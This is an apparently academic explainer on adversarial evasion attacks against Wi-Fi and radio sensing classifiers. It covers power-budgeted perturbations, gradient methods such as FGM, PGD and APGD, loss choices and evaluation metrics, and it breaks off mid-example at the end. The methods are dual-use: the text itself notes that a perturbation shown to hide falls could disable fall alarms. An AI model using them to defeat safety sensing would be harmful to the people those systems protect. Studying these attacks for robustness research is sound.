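# Non-targeted evasion attacks on sensing classifiers under a perturbation power budget

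## The attack, the sensing models it is aimed at, and the units of measurement

A sensing classifier is a trained model that assigns a label to a radio signal, or to a record of how a signal changed as it crossed a room. The label might be the type of modulation, whether a channel is busy, or whether somebody is walking or has fallen. An evasion attack changes the input so that the label is wrong, without changing the model. In the version most relevant to radio sensing, the attacker adds a signal, called the perturbation, whose power must stay under a fixed limit. The attack is non-targeted (many papers write "untargeted") when any wrong label counts as success.

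People moving about a room disturb the Wi-Fi signal between a router and a device such as a laptop, and a model on the device can learn to tell one kind of movement from another. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, took a model built for a set of recordings of six activities and worked out what would happen if the router added a perturbation to the part of each packet that the device measures. At a perturbation level of −3 dB, accuracy on the recordings of falls dropped almost to zero, meaning that the model gave nearly all of them some other label. Accuracy on the recordings of running fell much less.

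That result comes from recorded data, not a live radio link, and −3 dB is not a faint signal, as the conversions below show. The "attacker" is a router used to protect the people in the room from a device that watches them without consent, but the same perturbation would also stop a fall alarm in a care home from going off.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for an input x and outputs the most probable label. A loss function scores those probabilities against the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. Training changes the model to reduce the loss, while the attacker changes only the input to increase it.

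The loss only partly determines whether the classifier's answer is right. With six labels, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a right answer, because the true label has more than half of the probability. A loss above 1.79 guarantees a wrong answer, because the true label has less than a sixth and some other label must have more. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels.

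Most of the vocabulary comes from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, whose taxonomy AI 100-2e2025 sorts attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goal and knowledge. Evasion happens after training, while tampering with training is called poisoning. A targeted evasion attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose beforehand, while a non-targeted attack succeeds with any label except the true one. The taxonomy's wording can mislead because its general description of evasion refers to a change to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which is the targeted goal. The non-targeted goal appears only later, in the discussion of particular methods.

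Sources also classify evasion attacks differently, although this does not affect the mathematics. NIST classes evasion as a violation of integrity, meaning that the system produces wrong output, and uses "availability" for attacks that deny people the use of the system. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, describe their non-targeted attacks on activity recognition as simulated availability attacks and reserve "integrity" for targeted ones, such as impersonating another person.

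A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. NIST justifies this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between. An attacker who cannot see the target model can train a surrogate model to stand in for it and compute a perturbation against the surrogate. These perturbations also work on the target often enough that this is a standard method.

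"Black-box" is a loose term in practice. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call their transfer tests black-box, but their surrogate and target models learn from the same dataset, and NIST lists access to identically distributed data among the gray-box assumptions. The term also describes only what the attacker knows about the model. One comparison method that Kim and colleagues test is black-box in that it never accesses the target model, yet it needs the complete recording of a movement, including the part that has not happened yet, before it can compute anything. For radio attacks, not knowing the input, the radio path or the timing can matter as much as not knowing the model.

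### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to two 2004 papers on getting past linear spam filters, one by Dalvi and colleagues and one by Lowd and Meek. The modern form dates from 2013, when Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently used gradients to search for harmful changes to an input. A gradient gives the direction of change in the input that moves the model's output fastest. Biggio's group attacked classifiers with two labels, malicious and benign, where targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer. Szegedy's group worked on image classifiers with many labels and looked for the shortest perturbation that would produce a particular label.

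That early formulation fixed the outcome and minimised the length of the perturbation, whereas a non-targeted attack under a power budget fixes the length and leaves the outcome open. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest method for the fixed-size version, a single gradient step that changes every input value by the same small amount. None of this work was about radio. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) credits a study of Doppler sensors, which detect movement from the frequency shift of reflected waves, as the first to apply adversarial attacks to wireless activity recognition. Work on Wi-Fi and millimetre-wave radar followed.

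### Two kinds of input

Some sensing models take raw radio samples as input. A receiver measures the incoming wave many times a second, and each measurement is a complex number, which software stores as two real numbers, the in-phase and quadrature parts. A modulation classifier takes a short run of samples and identifies the scheme the transmitter used to put bits on the wave. A run of 128 samples is a 2 × 128 array, or 256 numbers. A model that detects whether a band is occupied can use the same kind of array or a spectrum computed from it.

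Waves add at the antenna, so the attacker's perturbation is added to the signal being received. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, write the received value as h·s + n + δ, where s is the transmitted symbol, h the effect of the path, n the receiver's noise and δ the perturbation. Their model recovers bits rather than classifying, but the sum is the same for a classifier at the same antenna.

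The other family of models takes as input the path's effect on the signal rather than the message the signal carries. Every Wi-Fi packet opens with a preamble that the receiver already knows. The receiver compares the preamble that arrives with the known one to estimate how the path weakened the wave and shifted its phase. It makes a separate estimate for each antenna pair on each subcarrier, one of the narrow frequency slots into which Wi-Fi divides its band. These estimates are the channel state information (CSI). When a person moves, the reflections change, which changes the CSI.

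Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, arrange the CSI in a 3 × 114 × T array, with three antenna pairs, 114 subcarriers and T packets, where T is between 50 and 500 for a few seconds of movement. They keep the amplitudes and drop the phases. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use 3 × 114 × 250 for laboratory recordings and 1 × 56 × 250 for recordings from commercial home devices. Their inputs therefore contain 85,500 and 14,000 numbers respectively, compared with 256 for the short run of radio samples. Some models first convert the CSI into a map of frequency against time. Radar models also commonly use maps, such as maps of reflected energy by speed and time, and the map sizes vary with the radar.

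Before data reaches a CSI model, the receiver estimates the channel, then software removes hardware offsets, filters out noise and normalises the values. A perturbation sent through the air has to survive all of this processing, but a researcher can bypass it by adding the perturbation directly to the processed array. The survey and Kim and colleagues both distinguish these cases and call the second a "digital" attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes run their attack digitally and treat the result as an upper bound on what an attacker with a transmitter could do.

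### Why the limit is on power

Write δ for the perturbation and N for its number of entries. Its squared length, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squares of the entries. For a sampled radio signal this is proportional to the signal's energy, and energy divided by duration is power. When every input has the same duration, a cap on one is a cap on the other. The budget is therefore

‖δ‖² ≤ P.

Image papers often limit the largest change to any single pixel instead, so that a person looking at the picture sees nothing odd. Radio attacks are limited by power because a transmitter has a maximum power, and because a strong perturbation disrupts ordinary communication and reveals the attack. Squared length is also convenient because, with the usual scaling, it is the same whether a signal is written as samples in time or as a set of frequencies, whereas the largest single entry can be tiny in one description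 and huge in the other. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of limit in one system that sends images by radio. It bounds the image perturbation by a norm, either its length or its largest entry, and the radio perturbation by transmit power.

A power limit and a cap on each entry allow quite different perturbations. If each of the 85,500 entries of a laboratory CSI input has size 1, an attacker allowed 1% of the input's energy could change every entry by 0.1 or change a single entry by 29. A cap of 0.1 on each entry permits the first perturbation and forbids the second. The power limit alone does not rule out spikes. Kim and colleagues avoid them because they damage the Wi-Fi link.

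### PSR and PNR

The perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR, compares the two energies in decibels. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes define it as

PSR = 10 log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²).

Energy goes with the square of length, so a perturbation with 1% of the energy has 10% of the length.

| PSR | Perturbation energy, as a share of the signal's | Perturbation length, as a share of the signal's |
|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |
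| −20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| −10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| −5 dB | 32% | 56% |
| −3 dB | 50% | 71% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes state their budgets as a signal-to-noise ratio that treats the perturbation as the noise. This is the inverse of the PSR, so a larger number means a weaker attack. A "20 dB budget" in their results is a PSR of −20 dB and allows 1% of the signal's energy, a 10 dB budget allows 10%, and a 5 dB budget allows about 32%. Their x is an array of channel estimates, so its squared length stands in for signal energy and is not a power measurable at the antenna.

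Real receivers have noise of their own, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio, PNR, sets the perturbation against that. In decibels the conversion is an addition:

PNR = PSR + SNR,

where SNR is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation exactly as strong as the noise has a PNR of 0 dB and a PSR of −10 dB. If the signal is 20 dB above the noise, the same PNR of 0 dB corresponds to a PSR of −20 dB. A paper can truthfully report that its attack stays at or below the noise level while the perturbation carries a tenth of the signal's energy in one experiment and a hundredth in another. It works the other way as well: a PSR without an SNR leaves open whether the perturbation would stand out from the noise. Saini and colleagues explicitly leave noise out of their PSR, so a reader has to bring in the SNR separately.

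Papers also differ in how they average. Kim and colleagues define PSR as the ratio of amplitudes averaged over time steps, subcarriers and transmit antennas. Suppose the preamble has amplitude 1 throughout. A perturbation of amplitude 0.5 everywhere has a PSR of 0.5 and a quarter of the signal's energy. A perturbation of amplitude 5 for a tenth of the time, and zero otherwise, has the same PSR but 2.5 times the signal's energy, which is 10 dB more than the first perturbation. This matters in practice because Kim and colleagues find that several rival attacks concentrate their strength in a few moments while theirs spreads it evenly, so equal PSRs in their comparisons need not mean equal energies.

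In the fall example, −3 dB corresponds to a perturbation with about 71% of the preamble's amplitude under the usual conversion for amplitude ratios (20 times the logarithm). With the factor of 10 used for power ratios, it would be 50%, which is still not small.

The PSR also depends on where power is measured. When the attacker and the legitimate transmitter are separate devices, their signals take separate paths, and the ratio at the receiver differs from the ratio at the transmitters by the difference in path loss. If both devices transmit with equal power and the attacker's path loses 15 dB more, the PSR is 0 dB at the transmitters and −15 dB at the receiver. Saini and colleagues measure power at the receiving antennas, while Fallahreyhani and colleagues use transmit power.

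Kim and colleagues also measure the perturbation at the transmitter, but the discrepancy mostly disappears because their attacker is the transmitter. If the router adds b to a preamble value x, the receiver still divides by x and estimates the channel h as h(x + b)/x = h + h·b/x. The relative change in the CSI is therefore b/x, the same ratio that the router set, though noise and later processing can still alter it.

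### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is accuracy under attack, the share of all inputs that the model still labels correctly. It is often called robust accuracy when a paper reports it with the attack and the budget. In this report, A₀ is accuracy without the attack and A is accuracy with it.

"Attack success rate" has more than one definition. One is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Another, used by Kim and colleagues, is the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀. The two are equal exactly when the attack never corrects a misclassification. An attacker can ensure this by leaving misclassified inputs alone, but only if it can see the model's outputs.

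Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly. An attack turns 760 of those wrong and 10 of the 50 existing errors right, leaving 200 correct, so accuracy falls from 95% to 20%. The share of correct inputs turned wrong is 760/950, or 80%. The relative accuracy loss is (95 − 20)/95, or 79%. These two measures are close here because the model started out accurate, but they can differ considerably for a poor model. Some papers report the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. That share is also 80% in this example, but it was already 5% before the attack.

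A relative loss of 100% means that the model is never right, which is worse than guessing. A model that guesses evenly among six activities is right a sixth of the time. If its clean accuracy was 95%, falling to that level is a relative loss of (95 − 16.7)/95, or 82%. With five activities, the figure is 79%. So an attack that scores 82% on this six-way recogniser may have only removed the information in the signal, and only a higher score shows that the model is wrong more often than it would be by guessing. Kim and colleagues mark the guessing level on their charts, at one in six for two datasets and one in five for the third, which makes the results easier to read than bare percentages.

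Average accuracy can also hide the accuracy on the one label that matters. In the fall example, average accuracy over all activities ended up near the guessing level, while accuracy on falls, the only figure that would count for a fall alarm, was almost zero.

ASR usually stands for attack success rate, or ratio, but Fallahreyhani and colleagues use it for the adversarial-to-signal power ratio, a measure of the attacker's effort that is closely related to PSR. An "ASR of −5 dB" in one paper and an "ASR of 50%" in another are therefore different quantities and can't be compared.

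### Noise of equal power as the baseline

Any radio receiver does worse when energy is added to its input, so a drop in accuracy as the perturbation grows does not by itself show that the perturbation's design mattered. The control is random noise with the same squared length, added at the same point and scored in the same way. Saini and colleagues draw Gaussian random numbers and rescale them so that the noise uses the budget exactly. The test should average over many draws because the noise is random.

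In theory, random noise should do much less damage than a well-chosen perturbation of the same power. Yang and colleagues explain the weakness of neural networks through a single linear layer, which multiplies the input by a list of weights w. A perturbation δ shifts the layer's output by w·δ. The shift is ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ when δ points along w. When δ points in a random direction, most of its contributions cancel, and the typical shift is smaller by a factor of √N, where N is the number of entries in the input. For 85,500 entries that factor is about 290. Actual networks are not linear, so the advantage may not be that large, but the argument explains why a perturbation that is weak as noise can still do harm when the attacker chooses its direction.

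Gradient attacks sometimes do no better than noise. Saini and colleagues ran the standard ones through a neural receiver and its error-correcting decoder, and got almost the same error curve as with Gaussian noise of equal power. At a PSR of 0 dB nearly every block of data failed, which would have looked like a successful attack without the noise curve for comparison. The gradients had shrunk to almost nothing on their way back through the decoder, so they gave the attacker no useful information. After a change of loss function, the best attack on one of the two receivers made half of the blocks fail at −10 dB, while noise needed −1.5 dB, about seven times the power, to do the same.

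The reduction in perturbation power at equal damage, in decibels, is a good measure of what an attack achieves, and it avoids the dispute over success rates. However, it requires the powers to match. Yang and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with an attack that moves every entry by ±ε. The attack has a squared length of Nε² if no entry of the gradient is zero, and noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ has an average squared length of Nτ². These are equal only when τ equals ε, so an experiment that varies τ and ε separately tests whether both perturbations can do harm but doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the gradient.

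## The optimisation problem and how it is solved

The attacker has an input x with true label y, a trained model and a power budget P. The non-targeted attack is the problem

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖² ≤ P,

where L is the loss. The allowed perturbations fill a ball of radius √P centred on zero. No label other than the true one appears in the formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the standard gradient attacks on image classifiers are all attempts at this kind of maximisation, some more thorough than others.

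### The minimum-power problem

A second formulation drops the budget and looks for the weakest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖² over all δ for which the model labels x + δ wrongly.

*Minimum Power Adversarial Attacks in Communication Signal Modulation Classification with Deep Learning* (Ke and Wang, 2022) uses this version against modulation classifiers. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) also uses it, but adds the power budget as a condition.

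P* denotes the smallest perturbation power that causes the classifier to misclassify a given input. A perturbation within a budget P can cause an error exactly when P is at least P*. The best success rate that any attack could reach on a test set at budget P is therefore the share of inputs with P* no greater than P. Conversely, an attacker who could tell whether an error exists within any given budget could find P* by bisection, raising the budget after each failure and lowering it after each success.

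A budget set at the average P* would still be too small for some signals. Ke and Wang's attack on VT-CNN2, a small network that radio researchers often use as a test target, needed a PSR of −24.8 dB on average. The figure ranged by modulation type from −43.1 dB for double-sideband amplitude modulation to −20.05 dB for continuous-phase frequency-shift keying. A fixed budget of −24.8 dB would probably leave many signals of the second type correctly labelled.

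Both problems have exact answers for a linear classifier with two labels. Suppose the model computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks the label from its sign. The shortest path from x to the decision boundary is parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, so the minimum power is P* = f(x)²/‖w‖². With a power budget of P, the optimal attack moves x a distance of √P in the same direction, and it succeeds if P exceeds P*.

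Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers approximate the solution. Ke and Wang replace the network with its linear approximation at x, move to where this approximation places the decision boundary, and repeat from there until the label changes. DeepFool, an earlier image attack described in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), also linearises the classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) try each wrong label in turn and keep the one that requires the least power.

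*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) minimises the squared length of the perturbation δ plus c times a penalty that stays positive until the model outputs a chosen wrong label. If c is too small, the perturbation does not produce that label, and if c is too large, it uses more power than necessary. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) finds c by binary search.

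When one of these methods finds a perturbation that causes an error, a weaker one may also exist, so the power of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on P*.

More power in the same direction isn't always better. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues point out that the best perturbation may use less than the full budget because a network's decision boundary is complicated. A line leaving x can enter a region where the classifier gives the wrong label and then leave it again. A perturbation that causes an error still fits within any larger budget, but it may stop working when the attacker scales it up.

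### The one-step solution

The budget version becomes easy if a straight-line approximation replaces the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x. For small δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ.

The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths:

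g·δ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ √P ‖g‖.

The first "≤" becomes an equality when δ points along g, and the second when δ uses the whole budget. Only one perturbation does both:

δ = √P · g/‖g‖.

This is the fast gradient method (FGM). It raises the linearised loss by √P ‖g‖, so doubling the rise takes four times the power, or about 6 dB more. The length of the gradient affects the size of the rise but not the perturbation. If the gradient is zero, it gives no direction for the perturbation.

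For a four-entry input with a gradient of (4, 2, 2, 1), which has length 5, and a budget of 0.04, FGM gives δ = (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04). This raises the linearised loss by 0.2 × 5 = 1.

If instead no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ, so the solution is δ = ε·sign(g). Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this step, usually called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for images. In the four-entry example, ε = 0.1 uses the same power as before, but the rise is 0.9 instead of 1.

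The sign step is less effective when the entries of the gradient are more unequal in size. If they vary like Gaussian random numbers, the sign step gets about 80% of the rise in loss and needs 2 dB more power to achieve the full rise. If 16 of 256 entries are equally large and the others are close to zero, it gets only about 25% and needs 12 dB more. The sign step is therefore a poor choice under a power budget when the loss depends mainly on a few parts of the signal.

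### How much more power noise needs

A well-aimed perturbation is √N times as effective as random noise on the linearised loss, just as it is in a single linear layer. For the 256 numbers in a short run of radio samples, √N is 16, so a step along the gradient raises the linearised loss 16 times as much as a typical random step of equal power. Noise would need 16² = 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to match it. The same calculation gives about 41 dB for the 14,000-entry CSI recordings and 49 dB for the 85,500-entry ones.

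Noise with 24 dB more power still does less damage, because half of all random directions lower the loss. In a linear model with two labels, noise 24 dB above P* crosses the boundary in about 16% of draws, and adding more power cannot raise that share above 50%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of Classifiers*, proved a general version for linear classifiers with any number of labels. The random noise needed to change a label is longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows like √N. The relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. However, their bounds are wide for a single random direction. With 256 entries and two labels, the factor lies between about 5 and 530 with a probability of at least 70%, so √256 = 16 is a rough guide.

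Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who is restricted to m random directions but can choose the best perturbation within them. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(N/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With 16 directions out of 256, the perturbation is four times as long, which requires 12 dB more power.

Numerical results roughly agree with this account. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 entries, where the classifier was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to adversarial perturbations. In Ke and Wang's tests on VT-CNN2, the sign step cut accuracy to about 9% at a PSR of −12 dB, while white noise needed a PSR of +12 dB to have the same effect.

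That gap is also 24 dB, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks. Random guessing among 11 modulation types gives 9% accuracy, and noise with 16 times the signal's energy would reduce almost any classifier to that level, whatever its gradients. Another network in the same tests had a gap of 20 dB.

### Why one step is not enough

The linear approximation gets worse with distance from x because the gradient changes. For example, suppose a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) raises the loss by δ₁ + 4δ₁δ₂, and the power budget is 1. The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so FGM puts all its power into the first input and the loss rises by 1. The second input has no effect on the loss while δ₁ is zero, but it does once δ₁ is nonzero. The best perturbation is about (0.76, 0.65), which raises the loss by 2.74.

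Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect in image classifiers. As they allowed larger perturbations, the successful ones lined up less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed partly against it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimisation. The attacker goes uphill.) Under a power budget it works as follows:

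1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and divide it by its length.
3. Add α times the result to δ, where α is the step size.
4. If δ is now longer than √P, shrink it to length √P without changing its direction. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Shrinking δ in step 4 projects it onto the nearest allowed point. Saini and colleagues use 100 steps with α equal to a tenth of the radius, so δ can move up to ten times the radius in total.

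Once δ reaches the surface of the ball, the projection cancels the outward part of each step and δ moves only sideways. It stops when the gradient at x + δ points straight outwards, which means that

δ = √P · g/‖g‖, with g computed at x + δ.

This is the FGM formula with the gradient taken at the end point instead of the starting point. Any best perturbation that uses the whole budget satisfies it, provided the gradient at the end point isn't zero. In the two-input example, the gradient at (0.76, 0.65) is about (3.6, 3.0), which points in the same direction as (0.76, 0.65).

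Other points can satisfy the condition too. In the example, (−0.64, −0.77) is a local maximum where the loss rises by only 1.33. PGD ends up there if it starts at (−0.5, −0.5), and more steps don't help. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts matter by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. They used image classifiers and limited each entry of the perturbation, so their results are only indirect evidence for radio models under a power budget.

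### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size α. Steps that are too long can carry δ back and forth past the maximum, and steps that are too short may not reach it before the iterations run out. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and those steps did no better in the end. A large number of iterations therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong.

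Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with a step size of 2√P, the diameter of the ball. Each update adds 75% of the newly projected step to 25% of the previous move, then projects the result. This keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are long.

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

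For a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search explores widely for a long initial phase, then can reduce its step size more often. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use APGD for their non-targeted attacks on Wi-Fi activity recognition, with cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five random restarts. They set the perturbation radius for each recording in proportion to the recording's norm, so a stronger recording gets a stronger perturbation.

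The automatic step size helps, but not by much on average. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist per-entry attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with APGD and 54.84% with the fixed-step version that most often did best.

### Power accounting over several steps

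Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues use another multi-step method for radio signals. They split the power budget P equally over E steps, each along the gradient computed at the signal plus the steps so far. The attacker can transmit only one perturbation at a time, so it sends the sum of the steps, rescaled to power P.

The rescaling is necessary because the sum of the steps does not always have power P. A step of power P/E has length √(P/E). If all the steps point the same way, their sum has length E√(P/E) = √(EP) and power EP. Ten aligned steps would therefore have ten times the power budget, an excess of 10 dB. If the steps are all at right angles, the sum has power P. If they partly cancel, it has less, and the rescaling makes the signal stronger.

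Scaling the sum gives the final signal the right power but moves it away from the point where the search ended. With ten aligned steps, the method computes the last gradient at a point 2.8 times as far from x as the signal the attacker sends. The loss may be quite different at these two points, and scaling can turn a wrong label back into the right one.

Rescaling can still work well, though nothing guarantees that it will on a real network. In the two-input example, two steps of power 0.5 lead to (0.94, 0.67), which has a power of 1.33. Rescaled to a power of 1, the perturbation becomes (0.82, 0.58) and raises the loss by 2.70, close to the maximum of 2.74.

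PGD projects the perturbation back into the power budget P after every step. An attack can instead take E steps of length √P/E, whose sum cannot be longer than √P. Whichever method is used, the budget applies to the power of the final signal, after all scaling.

### High loss is not the same as an error

All the methods for the budget problem are designed to increase the loss, but the attacker wants a wrong label. With C labels, the classifier's label is correct if the loss is below log 2 (0.69) and wrong if the loss is above log C, but it could be either in between. The upper threshold is 1.79 for six labels and 2.40 for 11 modulation types.

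For a model that only decides whether a channel is busy or idle, the thresholds coincide, so a higher loss always brings the attacker closer to an error. With more labels, the model can be right or wrong when the loss falls between the thresholds.

Maximising the cross-entropy loss can therefore lead to a perturbation that does not cause a misclassification. Suppose one perturbation of an input to an 11-label classifier leaves the true label with a probability of 10% and each of the others with 9%. The classifier is still correct, although the loss is 2.30. Another perturbation gives the true label 45% and one other label 55%, which causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation.

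Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use an example of this kind in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* to argue that an attack can fail even if it finds the true maximum of the loss. In their example, the loss of the correctly labelled point grows without limit as the number of labels increases. Sensing models usually have few labels, which keeps the ambiguous range narrow. The example also doesn't show how often both kinds of point exist within the same budget for an actual model. An attacker with access to the model can reduce the risk of failure by checking the label after every step and keeping any perturbation that causes an error.

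A different objective removes the ambiguity. A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. If z_y is the logit of the true label and z_j is that of another label, the classifier is wrong when z_j − z_y is positive for some j. Robey and colleagues maximise this difference over every wrong label j and every perturbation δ within the budget. They prove that if the maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error, and otherwise no perturbation within the budget does. They run a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keep the best result, so 11 modulation types require ten searches. The proof assumes that the searches find the true maximum.

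### When the gradient fades

In practice, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero when the model is almost certain of the right answer. This gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight p_y − 1 for the true label y and p_i for every other label i, where p_i is the model's probability for label i. When p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so all the weights are nearly zero. In theory the attacker can still divide the gradient by its tiny length to get a direction, but this fails if rounding has already turned the whole gradient into zeros.

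This can happen without the model being any harder to fool. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the probabilities far more extreme but leaves every label unchanged. Croce and Hein show the effect on an image model by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, nearly all the gradient entries were zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits made the attack much more effective without changing the classifier's decisions.

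Margin losses avoid this by using the logits directly. The non-targeted form of Carlini and Wagner's loss is the largest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the true label. It is positive when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink just because the probabilities are extreme. The loss still changes with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein propose the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

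For logits of 12, 9 and 2, with the true label first, the margin loss is 9 − 12 = −3 and the ratio is −3/(12 − 2) = −0.3. If the logits are 100 times as large, the margin loss becomes −300 but the ratio is still −0.3. The ratio needs at least three labels, so it can't be used on a busy-or-idle detector, which has only two.

In Croce and Hein's tests on the 43 image models, changing the loss mattered more than changing the step-size rule. APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the ratio. But for models trained to resist power-limited attacks, they found only marginal differences between the losses. These models are the closer match to radio, so cross-entropy may often be good enough for a radio classifier.

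When Saini and colleagues attacked two neural receivers, the gradient of the standard loss faded to a length of only about 10⁻⁷ on one receiver and 10⁻⁹ on the other. A 100-step PGD attack did no better than a single step.

Their margin loss measures how far each bit's value before error correction falls short of a confident correct answer. The gradient of this loss does not pass through the decoder, and its length was about 10⁻³ on both receivers. These receivers recover bits rather than assign labels, but a sensing model with a similar processing chain could mask its gradients in the same way.

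### What the mathematics leaves open

If an attack finds an error within the power budget, it proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input, and anyone with the model can verify this by checking the perturbation's power and the resulting label. If the attack finds no error, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have stopped at a local maximum, followed a vanishing gradient or maximised the wrong loss. No method in this section guarantees finding the global maximum for a general neural network.

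Weak attacks have led researchers to overestimate the robustness of their defences. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks and ran them on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers that proposed defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation with the same power. A stronger attack can lower this accuracy, so a model may still be vulnerable even if every attack tried so far has failed.

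## Why the attacker does not choose the output class

A non-targeted attacker's objective includes only the true label. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier distinguishes BPSK, QPSK, QAM16 and QAM64, and an attack on a QAM16 signal succeeds if the classifier assigns any of the other three labels.

A non-targeted attacker does not choose the output class, whether or not the loss is cross-entropy. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) defines the attacker's exact objective as a zero-one loss, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and substitutes cross-entropy because it has a useful gradient. Every wrong label has a zero-one loss of 1, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one wrong label to another. Which label the classifier outputs depends on the model, the input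 and the search method.

### The gradient is a mixture of directions

The cross-entropy gradient is the weighted sum of logit gradients from the previous section, with weight p_y − 1 for the true label y and p_k for any other label k. Because the probabilities add up to 1, p_y − 1 is minus the total probability of the wrong labels. The sum can therefore be rearranged as

∇L = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over every wrong label k.

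Each bracket is the direction in which label k gains on the true label fastest. The gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the model's probability for that label. A label contributes more if the model gives it a high probability, or if its score gains quickly on the true label's score. An unlikely label can outweigh a likely one if its score gains quickly enough.

A targeted attacker lowers the loss on a chosen label t instead, by following the direction

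Σ p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k), summed over every label k except t.

Here ∇z_t appears in every bracket, so every term favours the same label.

### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier gives an input scores of 0, −1 and −2 for labels A, B and C, and A is the true label. Under a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂), A's score is constant, B's has gradient (1, 0) and C's has gradient (0, 4), so the scores become 0, −1 + δ₁ and −2 + 4δ₂.

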